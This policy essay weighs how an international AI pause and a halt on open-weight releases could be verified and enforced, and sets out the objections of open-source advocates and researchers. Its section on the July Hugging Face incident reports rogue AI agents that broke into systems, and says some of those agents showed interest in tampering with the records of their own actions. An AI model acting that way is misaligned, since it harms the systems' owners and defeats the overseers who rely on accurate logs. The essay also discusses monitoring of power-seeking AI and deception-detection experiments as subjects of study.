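Inspectors can keep track of the people likely to have new ideas, even though they can't measure the ideas themselves. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Under the draft, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, follow where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Regular interviews with 5,000 people would be expensive but possible. However, about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI.

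The draft also tries to make it safer for insiders to speak up. Countries would have to ban retaliation against whistleblowers, void confidentiality contracts that stop them from reporting violations, and offer them and their families asylum. These protections should work best against big projects, where any one of hundreds of people might talk. Baker and colleagues warn that their effectiveness depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

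The same is true of the other methods. A large secret training run needs many chips, a lot of electricity and a large staff, so inspectors have several independent chances to discover it. A small project may evade every method. The six sources of assurance therefore back each other up much better for pretraining than for research or modest post-training runs.

Research restrictions would have serious drawbacks even if they worked. Methods that make models safer often make them more capable too, so officials would have to decide which safety research to allow. A ban on more efficient chips would mean using more electricity to run the models that remain legal. Tracking researchers and their jobs would also give governments a tool they could abuse. Scher and colleagues admit this, but they argue that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more dangerously.

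Past attempts to restrict technical knowledge have had mixed results. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even in private. Few countries have built nuclear weapons since, which may count in the law's favour, but a weapons programme also needs rare materials and large plants, which are easier to control than knowledge. The United States also used arms-export rules to restrict cryptography until 1996, then largely gave up. Cryptography is the closer comparison, since anyone with an ordinary computer could use it.

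The case for these restrictions depends heavily on how long the pause lasts. If methods improve threefold a year, a one-year pause could do without them by lowering its thresholds. Over ten years, the computing needed for the same result would fall by a factor of nearly 60,000, so lowering the thresholds would not be enough. If AI systems came to do much of the research, interviews with human researchers would miss most of it.

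### Stopping a release

Rules on open-weight releases need much less inspection of this kind. A company that publishes a model wants people to find it, so it announces the release and posts the files on a well-known site such as Hugging Face or its Chinese counterpart, Alibaba's ModelScope. The hosts know which account uploaded a file, when, and how many people downloaded it. Governments could tell a few hosts to reject new models above a capability limit and tell developers not to submit them.

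A ban on official releases would stop nearly all lawful publication. Meta, Moonshot and Z.ai have offices, staff and customers, so they would have a lot to lose by openly defying their own governments. The ban would be the easiest rule of a wider pause to enforce in a country that wanted to enforce it.

Hosts would have more trouble with the huge number of modified models. They could test the largest and most popular uploads for dangerous capabilities, but they couldn't tell from a file whether its maker stayed below a limit of 10²² FLOP of further training. For these models, a capability test is more practical than a compute threshold, and it remains useful as training methods improve.

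Enforcement would fail once people had copied the weights. In 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights for anyone to download. Hosts can still remove a leaked model from their sites, which makes it harder to find and may keep it from casual users, but the people most likely to misuse it would be among the least affected.

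The penalties in the MIRI draft include sanctions, the surrender of chips and, as a last resort, sabotage or military attacks on a data centre. They could interrupt a training run that takes months, but they could only deter a release, because publication takes minutes and nobody can reverse it. Enforcement would therefore have to concentrate on the period between training and publication, when a few developers still hold all the copies. The most useful measures would be strong security at those companies, a duty to tell the regulator about every finished model, and tests before any transfer of the weights.

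### Are open weights easier to verify?

One argument against a release ban is that rival countries can verify open models more easily. If China's best models are public, American evaluators can test them without asking permission, and Chinese evaluators can do the same with American ones.

Evaluators with the weights can fine-tune a model to see what capabilities it could gain, and the developer can't give them a weaker version than everyone else gets.

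Published weights give inspectors limited evidence of whether a developer complied with a pause. From the weights of DeepSeek-V4, inspectors can confirm how many parameters the larger model uses at a time, but not how many tokens DeepSeek trained it on, so they couldn't calculate the training compute. They also couldn't tell from the weights how much reinforcement learning followed, or whether the training data came from another company's model.

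Publishing the full training record, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3, would give an inspector far more to check. But a developer could give inspectors the same records privately, without releasing the weights, under the kind of supervised access the MIRI draft requires for monitored runs.

Open weights also can't show what a developer has kept back. Baker and colleagues point out that checking public AI products of any kind misses violations that never become public. A country could publish a series of modest models while secretly training a much stronger one, and its openness might even make rivals less suspicious.

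A release ban would still leave rivals knowing less about each other's progress, unless they agreed to test each other's unreleased models. But even if releases continued, neither side could tell from them whether the other was obeying limits on training.

### Whether China and others would take part

The number of countries that have to take part depends on the activity being restricted. A limit on frontier pretraining needs only the few countries with very large clusters, but a halt on open-weight releases needs every country with a developer whose models are worth copying, because people anywhere can use a model once one developer publishes it.

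China would gain a good deal from a limit on pretraining. The United States would give up its lead, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, and China would get an equal vote over the agreement. Both countries could keep running and selling their existing models. If Chinese leaders also came to fear losing control of AI, they would have the same reason to stop as anyone else.

The rest of a wider pause would be harder on China than on the United States. Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models, so a halt on releases would lose them more customers and influence than it would American companies, whose best models are mostly closed. Limits on distillation would also mainly affect companies behind the leaders. The MIRI draft adds restrictions on better chips, which China is still trying to catch up in making, and requires consensus in the Executive Council before anyone transfers chip-making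 equipment. The United States could therefore veto China's purchases of that equipment even though China had joined.

The United States and China could conceivably still strike a bargain in which the United States stops the pretraining in which it leads and China stops the releases in which it leads. But each side would have to believe that the other was complying. Either country could see within hours if a company in the other published a model, but neither could so easily see inside the other's data centres. China might reasonably complain that everyone could see its concession, while it would have to take the American one on trust.

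Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. He doesn't expect today's leaders to accept anything similar for AI unless they come to see it as necessary to avoid a catastrophe. Satellite images and records of electricity use and chip sales could provide some assurance about military sites without foreign inspectors having to enter them.

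Other countries would have a simpler incentive to join. Under the MIRI draft, only members could buy AI chips or run large clusters, and members could impose sanctions on countries that stayed out. Taiwan, home of TSMC, would need a special arrangement because many governments don't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the one under which it already accepts international nuclear inspections. These incentives are strong for a country that wants new chips, but weaker for one that only hosts a website with model weights, which requires no AI chips.

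The United States and China have begun talks, but at a much more basic level. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The next exchange was due by November.

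An incident channel between two countries could help if a dangerous model leaked or an AI agent from one attacked systems in the other. The MIRI plan includes similar secure communications in its second stage, tests of ways to verify chip use in its third, and binding limits on training only in its fourth.

It is unclear whether open weights are on the dialogue's agenda. In August the White House exempted open-weight models, including Chinese ones, from its voluntary tests, which suggests that it was not then seeking international limits on them. China has little reason to raise the subject while its companies benefit from publishing open weights.

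## Objections from open-source advocates and researchers

The American technology industry made the best-known case for open weights in its letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which responded to a possible ban on Chinese models rather than a pause. According to Anthropic, reports that month suggested that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Such a ban would take away models that people already use, but only in one country. A halt on releases would leave existing models available and stop new ones, ideally everywhere. Some arguments against the ban therefore apply equally to a halt, while others are much weaker against it.

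### The July letter

The signatories compare open-weight models to open-source software, which its pioneers defended in the 1980s and which now supports most of the internet. They expect open-weight models to play a similar role in AI. A hospital or start-up could adapt an advanced model without training one, paying frontier prices for routine work, or being locked in to a single supplier. On safety, they argue that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that a broad community of researchers can find weaknesses and develop safeguards.

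The letter's signatories ask policymakers to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defend distillation as a normal technique and want targeted legal measures against unlawful copying. Willison calls the support for distillation the one surprising part of the letter.

The first version of Nvidia's letter had 25 signatories, including Nvidia itself, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face. The later copy on Microsoft's website has more than 270, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic is the most conspicuous absence. The list also omits Thinking Machines, the leading Chinese developers of open models, and Ai2, which published everything about Olmo 3.

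Many of the signatories would gain from cheap models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, and smaller companies build products on top of them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, an issue of his AI newsletter, calls this commoditising a complement, meaning that a company profits when something its customers must buy alongside its own product becomes cheap. Microsoft and Meta are in odd positions. M.G. Siegler, a technology writer, points out that Microsoft owns around 25% of OpenAI, and that Meta signed although it now works mainly on closed models.

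Closed developers have the opposite interest, since a good free model undercuts what they sell. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi, a Cornell professor who discloses that he also works for Google DeepMind, doubts that apps and serving systems alone can justify the closed companies' valuations. He also criticizes Hugging Face. He says it asked OpenAI for a $100 million "settlement" after the July attack, and that the proposed settlement looked like a gift to Hugging Face's own platform. Since everyone in this dispute has a motive, pointing to motives doesn't help much in deciding who is right.

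In his reply, Amodei agrees that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. He rejects the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and wants tests to settle the question.

Mowshowitz is much harsher, calling the letter a list of platitudes that people can sign without giving anything up. He argues that the safety benefits of open-source software mostly don't carry over to weights, and he seems right about inspection. A programmer can read code, find a mistake and correct it for everyone, but nobody can read a model's weights that way, and a repaired version doesn't replace the copies people already have.

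He also thinks most advocates of open weights don't expect AI to become much more capable than it is now, and this is probably the main source of the disagreement. If capabilities are close to levelling off, a halt on releases would give up real benefits and prevent very little harm. Someone who expects AI systems that can design pathogens or automate research will find it hard to defend releasing the weights of every one.

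### Concentration of power

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has made the political argument most prominently. In his newspaper essay *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026), he asked who would have access to superintelligence. The Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) quotes him contrasting a technology "restricted to a few institutions" with "a tool that empowers everyone". In a second essay in August, he warned that concentrated control would lead to worse outcomes for everyone else. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he wrote that most other AI companies build for companies, governments and other institutions.

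Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta released the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, alongside that essay. Zuckerberg also said that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases. Mowshowitz objects that in the first essay Zuckerberg uses "superintelligence" to mean something much tamer, a useful product like smart glasses, and so never considers whether people could control an actual superintelligence.

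The software developer antirez writes that AI might cause human extinction, but he denies that open models are the source of the danger. He worries about concentrated power, with a few chief executives making hard choices for humanity "without the required background and legitimacy". Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, thinks open weights could determine whether people live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs", because a downloaded model is the only kind a user truly owns.

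An episode from June supports the open-source advocates. When the US government restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, the company disabled both for everyone. Customers could do nothing about it, whereas no government could have switched off a copy of the open-weight model GLM-5.2 running on a customer's own server.

Open weights are less convincing as a check on frontier companies. Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel hopes that independent models could monitor these companies' systems, since a model with a different origin might be more likely to report a conspiracy among those systems. His guest Ajeya Cotra, who worked on an outside investigation of the July attack, thinks this is unrealistic because open models will be much less capable than the systems they're meant to monitor. She expects the greatest danger at the frontier companies, where an AI system seeking power would have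 huge amounts of compute close at hand, and thinks most governance should focus there.

Mowshowitz adds that publishing a sufficiently dangerous model could leave people less free, because once anyone could run it, a government that wanted to prevent catastrophe would have to monitor what everyone did with their computers. Barnett's argument about monitoring inference supports the same conclusion. Stopping a handful of companies from publishing a model requires far less surveillance.

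A pause on open-weight releases would concentrate power most if closed developers could keep training, since they would pull steadily further ahead of what everyone else could run. A pause that also stopped their training would freeze their lead and might give competitors in related businesses time to adjust. Even then, the owners of the best existing models could raise prices or turn customers away, and no newer open models would be released to compete with theirs. A long pause would therefore need rules on access and price like those governments apply to other essential services, but no existing pause proposal includes such rules.

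### Defenders who need their own models

The July attack on Hugging Face gave supporters of open weights their best example. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intruder that entered through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company first detected the intrusion through a system that uses language models to sort its security alerts.

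The investigators then had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. They wanted AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, find which credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This required submitting real attack commands and exploit code, and the safety filters on commercial models blocked the requests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an account from DeepLearning.AI, identifies those commercial models as Claude Opus and Fable.

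Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own hardware. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company's systems. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an attack. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written for security practitioners, also advises planning for blocked requests.

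Patel, who read the investigators' reports closely, found no evidence that open models provided significant defence during the attack on Hugging Face. On his podcast, he said that even rebuilding a core cluster hadn't stopped the agents, and that something at OpenAI finally ended their activity. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* concludes that the company mostly used GLM-5.2 to investigate afterwards. Some accounts credit the model with more. According to ChinaTalk, Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CNBC that the company had contained the attack "very quickly using this model". Chinese state media reported that GLM-5.2 had saved the day.

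Hugging Face's disclosure states that the experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", but the company's co-founder Clément Delangue wrote on X that all defenders need more powerful models without restrictions, "especially open ones", as quoted in CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. In the same article, Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, argues that rules restricting legitimate defenders while attackers have capable models create "an asymmetric disadvantage".

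The usual reply is that vetted defenders should get better access to closed models. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, but only after the attack was over. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Baird, told the same reporters that companies should control who gets which capabilities instead of refusing everyone or removing the safeguards.

Trusted access solves the problem of refusals only for organisations that already have it when an attack begins. Confidentiality can still be a problem, because a hospital may be unwilling or legally unable to send patient records and passwords to an outside company during a break-in. A closed developer could run its model for the hospital in an isolated environment, but someone would have to arrange that in advance.

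The case is weaker against a pause than against the ban that officials were reportedly considering. GLM-5.2 had been public for about a month, so Hugging Face could still have used it the same way under a halt on new releases. But the compute-cap treaty bans possession of models above its limit, so Hugging Face might have had to delete the model before it could use it.

A release halt would deny defenders the next open model. The July attack counts against a halt that leaves closed training alone, because the attackers were agents built on a closed company's newest models and the defender was using a weaker public one. If closed models kept improving while public ones did not, organisations without privileged access would be less well prepared each year for a similar escape.

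### Research without new models

In 2023 Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability at the research group EleutherAI, argued that an AI pause would backfire, partly by damaging the research meant to make AI safe. (Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it works.) Her argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt, so safety researchers need to test an idea, see it fail and correct it.
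2. A pause would confine those tests to models no stronger than GPT-4, which developers could already control fairly well.
3. Researchers had worked without capable models before GPT-3 arrived in 2020, and produced theories that have aged badly.
4. A pause would bring back those conditions.

She also thought safety research and capability research almost inseparable, so that holding back one would hold back the other.

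The second and fourth steps have weakened since she wrote. A pause starting now would leave researchers with systems far more capable than GPT-4 and much clearer failures to study. According to ChinaTalk, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that at least a fifth of the agents in the July incident were interested in tampering with the records of their own actions. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, wrote that the best safety researchers he knew were making ten times as much progress as two years earlier, and that six months of research at the present level of capability would make the world vastly safer. Another commentator quoted by Mowshowitz contrasted today's research agenda with the days of GPT-3, when people had to invent AI safety from first principles.

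The first step of Belrose's argument still holds, since findings about today's models may not apply to their successors. A pause only delays finding out whether they do. Six months of work on existing systems would probably be very productive, but it's less obvious that a tenth year would be.

Researchers outside the big companies depend more directly on open weights. Cotra is wary of what open models will be able to do, but calls them important objects of study because interpretability and safety findings from them may transfer to closed models. The table applies the MIRI draft's limits to some illustrative experiments and two published ones. It estimates training compute with the rough formula, and counts 2 FLOP per parameter per token for experiments that only run a model.

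| Study | Approximate FLOP | Treatment under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Recording a 32-billion-parameter model's internal activity over 1 billion tokens | 6 × 10¹⁹ | No limit, since nothing is trained |
| Training a 670-million-parameter network to sort those recordings into recognisable concepts | 4 × 10¹⁸ | No approval |
| Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens to make it deceptive, then trying to detect the deception | 2 × 10¹⁸ | No approval |
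| Pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion filtered tokens | 6 × 10²⁰ | No approval |
| Pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 billion filtered tokens | 2 × 10²² | Approval |
| Longest run in Khatri and colleagues' reinforcement learning study, if done on H100s | 2 to 7 × 10²² | Approval |
| Pretraining Olmo 3 again on filtered data | 1 × 10²⁴ | Banned without an exemption |

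Ordinary interpretability work and most fine-tuning experiments use well under 10²² FLOP. A team could repeat the deception experiment a thousand times on fresh copies of the model and use only 2 × 10²¹ FLOP in total. The cap of 10²³ FLOP would mainly affect researchers studying large-scale reinforcement learning. Pretraining experiments would be restricted sooner, which would hold back research on filtering training data, one of the more promising safeguards for open models.

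Limits on memory could inconvenience researchers even when their experiments need little computation. Kimi K3 is slightly too big for an unmonitored cluster, so a university group that wanted to study its internals would have to work in a declared facility.

The draft's restrictions on research could harm universities more than either compute limit would. A student who found a way to train models with much less compute might use only 10¹⁹ FLOP to demonstrate it, but publishing the result could still be illegal.

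Researchers can study many questions for years with the open models they already have, especially Olmo 3, whose training data is also public. They need newer models to study behaviour that appears only in more capable systems, and to check whether safety methods that work on today's models still work on those systems. Existing open models will soon be obsolete if closed developers keep training, but if training stops everywhere, they will stay about as close to the frontier as they were when the pause began.

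Developers could give researchers the access they need without publishing new weights. Cotra said her team couldn't run the model involved in the July attack and had to work from transcripts, which GPT-5.6 Sol helped them read. Supervised access to that model would have helped them more than the release of a different one. Mowshowitz endorses Neil Chowdhury's suggestion that developers let researchers examine a model's internal workings (white-box access) without putting the weights online. He warns against letting researchers download the weights, as Meta did with its first LLaMA model, which later leaked.

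Under supervised access, a company could turn away a critic, or take so long to answer that a doctoral student ran out of time. For other teams to repeat a published experiment, the developer must also keep the same version of the model available for years. Belrose expected that requiring government approval for safety research would slow it substantially, as drug regulation slows medicine.

An exemption would work better if a public body granted it, had to decide within a few weeks and protected the researcher's right to publish. The MIRI draft lets its technical body exempt safety evaluations but sets no deadline for its decisions. Even a good scheme would favour established institutions over independent researchers, who currently only need to download a model to study it.

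### Is there added risk?

Open-source advocates often argue that critics blame open models for harms that people could cause anyway. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made this objection more precise in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) by asking for the marginal risk, which is the harm an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. To assess it, an analyst has to identify a threat, measure the risk and defences that exist without open models, show what the model adds, and consider how easily defenders could adapt. The paper concluded that existing research was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk. The July signatories similarly ask for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms".

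This was a fair criticism in 2024, when much of the worry about open models rested on demonstrations that a model would answer an alarming question. The evidence on cyberattacks is now much better, because testers have used GLM-5.3 to build working exploits cheaply. Someone with a search engine and an older open model couldn't have done this nearly as cheaply.

Those tests measure what an attacker could do, but there is still no evidence of what attackers have done with GLM-5.3. The added risk in biology is even more uncertain.

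A pause on open-weight releases should be judged by comparing each new model with those that would remain public, such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. This comparison supports the advocates' case when the new model's capabilities are modest, but weakens it when the model would be the first open one with a dangerous skill.

Alexander accepts that criminals will misuse open models but opposes restricting the models before a disaster happens. He expects governments to do little before a disaster and a great deal after one. He thinks AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective, so the first AI-assisted attack would probably kill very few people and provoke a ban. He notes that the median death toll in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents is zero. He also says that most AI safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral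 on open weights, and he would rather they saved their political influence for the risk of AI takeover, where there may be no small disaster first.

He names the best counterargument himself. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody might attempt an attack during the short period when AI is only mildly helpful. A simple formula shows how much depends on this. If attempts occur independently at an average rate of a per year, and the mild period lasts t years, the chance of no warning is:

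e^(−a × t)

With one attempt every two years and a mild period of one year, the chance of no warning is 61%. With two attempts a year, it falls to 14%. For cyberattacks, which happen every day, it is almost zero. The rates for biology are invented, and Alexander expects attempts to become more common as AI makes them easier, but his strategy still suits cyberattacks much better than pandemics.

A warning would also come too late to contain the model that caused it, because nobody could recall the weights. Alexander's approach works if the first model to cause a disaster is only slightly dangerous. Mowshowitz, too, expects smaller disasters from human misuse to come first if progress isn't too sudden. But he fears that governments won't respond seriously until something catastrophic happens, and cites the muted reaction to the Hugging Face attack.

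### Handing the field to others

The July signatories warn that restrictions could "drive innovation overseas". Belrose had made a broader version of this argument about pauses. She thought a truly international pause very unlikely, because each country would gain so much by refusing to join or cheating. If only Western countries paused, she expected others to invest heavily to try to overtake them. She also expected the least cautious researchers to move abroad, or stay at home and train models on foreign computers.

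The objection is close to decisive against a halt on releases in only one country. An American halt would hardly change what an attacker could download, and Chinese developers would gain customers. CNA reports that GLM-5.2 is already gaining users in Silicon Valley because it is cheap and nearly as good at coding as the leading American models. China shows no sign of joining a halt voluntarily. ChinaTalk finds that official opinion there still strongly favours openness, and expects no major reversal barring a sudden incident.

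Amodei would also consider such a halt futile, but for a different reason. His main fear is an authoritarian government with stronger AI than the United States, and he points out that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret and given only to the Chinese military. China could do that whether or not it published its other models. He would instead restrict China's supply of chips, because he thinks it needs American chips to build more powerful models than the United States. If he's right, chip controls would also slow a country that refused to join a pause, though they wouldn't stop it from eventually passing rivals that had stopped training.

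The objection has little force against a pause that binds every country with a leading developer. Adam Thierer, a critic of AI regulation, argued that people at AI companies who long for a global pause are hypocrites unless they quit. Mowshowitz answers that people can want everyone to stop without being committed to stopping alone. He compares this to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag together, but one who waits for partners who never come gets nothing. He concedes that groups often fail at this game, so he looks to treaties. Scher and colleagues designed their agreement for the same reason, but no one has shown that the United States and China would sign it.

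Belrose also worried that if a government lifted a pause all at once, capabilities could jump, leaving little time to notice and correct mistakes. She considered such jumps the main source of catastrophic risk from AI that doesn't share human aims. She assumed that chip performance for a given price would keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it had from 2006 to 2021, so the same money would buy 16 times as much computing after a ten-year pause.

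Over a two-year pause, chips alone would contribute a factor of only about 1.7. If research also continued to make training three times as efficient each year, the combined factor would be nearly 16. Later proposals address this in two ways. Finke would raise the compute cap in steps, which limits the jump, but Belrose doubted that governments would manage a careful schedule once the pause had become a political fight. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on better chips and training methods, which addresses the cause but requires much more intrusive enforcement.

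### Monitoring and abuse

Belrose's gravest objection is to that enforcement. She believed that a global pause would be harmful even if governments could achieve it, because an authority strong enough to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny. She also feared war, since countries that joined the pause would be tempted to attack those that hadn't before falling too far behind them. The MIRI draft does allow military attacks on data centres as a last resort.

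Scher and colleagues answer that a race to build superintelligence would concentrate power even more, which won't persuade people who doubt that superintelligence is near. But some parts of a wider pause require much more surveillance than others, and an opponent of one part needn't reject the rest. Inspectors who count chips in large data centres learn little about private life. A rule against publishing strong new models mostly affects a few companies and hosting sites. Interviewing thousands of researchers and controlling what they may teach or publish is far closer to what Belrose feared.

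Many people who have called for a pause wanted research to continue. The 2023 open letter, signed by AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, also supported continued research. In 2026 roon wrote that he would likely press a "magic button" for a global slowdown in capabilities, which he valued for the safety research it would make possible. Neither the letter nor his post discusses the MIRI draft's restrictions, but both are hard to reconcile with broad restrictions on research. If safety and capability research overlap as much as Belrose thought, officials who tried to ban only dangerous research would regularly stop the safety work that the pause was supposed to allow time for.

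Someone who holds this view can still support a short pause, because it need not restrict research. Belrose's objection is therefore much more serious for the decades-long halt that Scher and colleagues envisage than for the six-month pause that the 2023 letter proposed.
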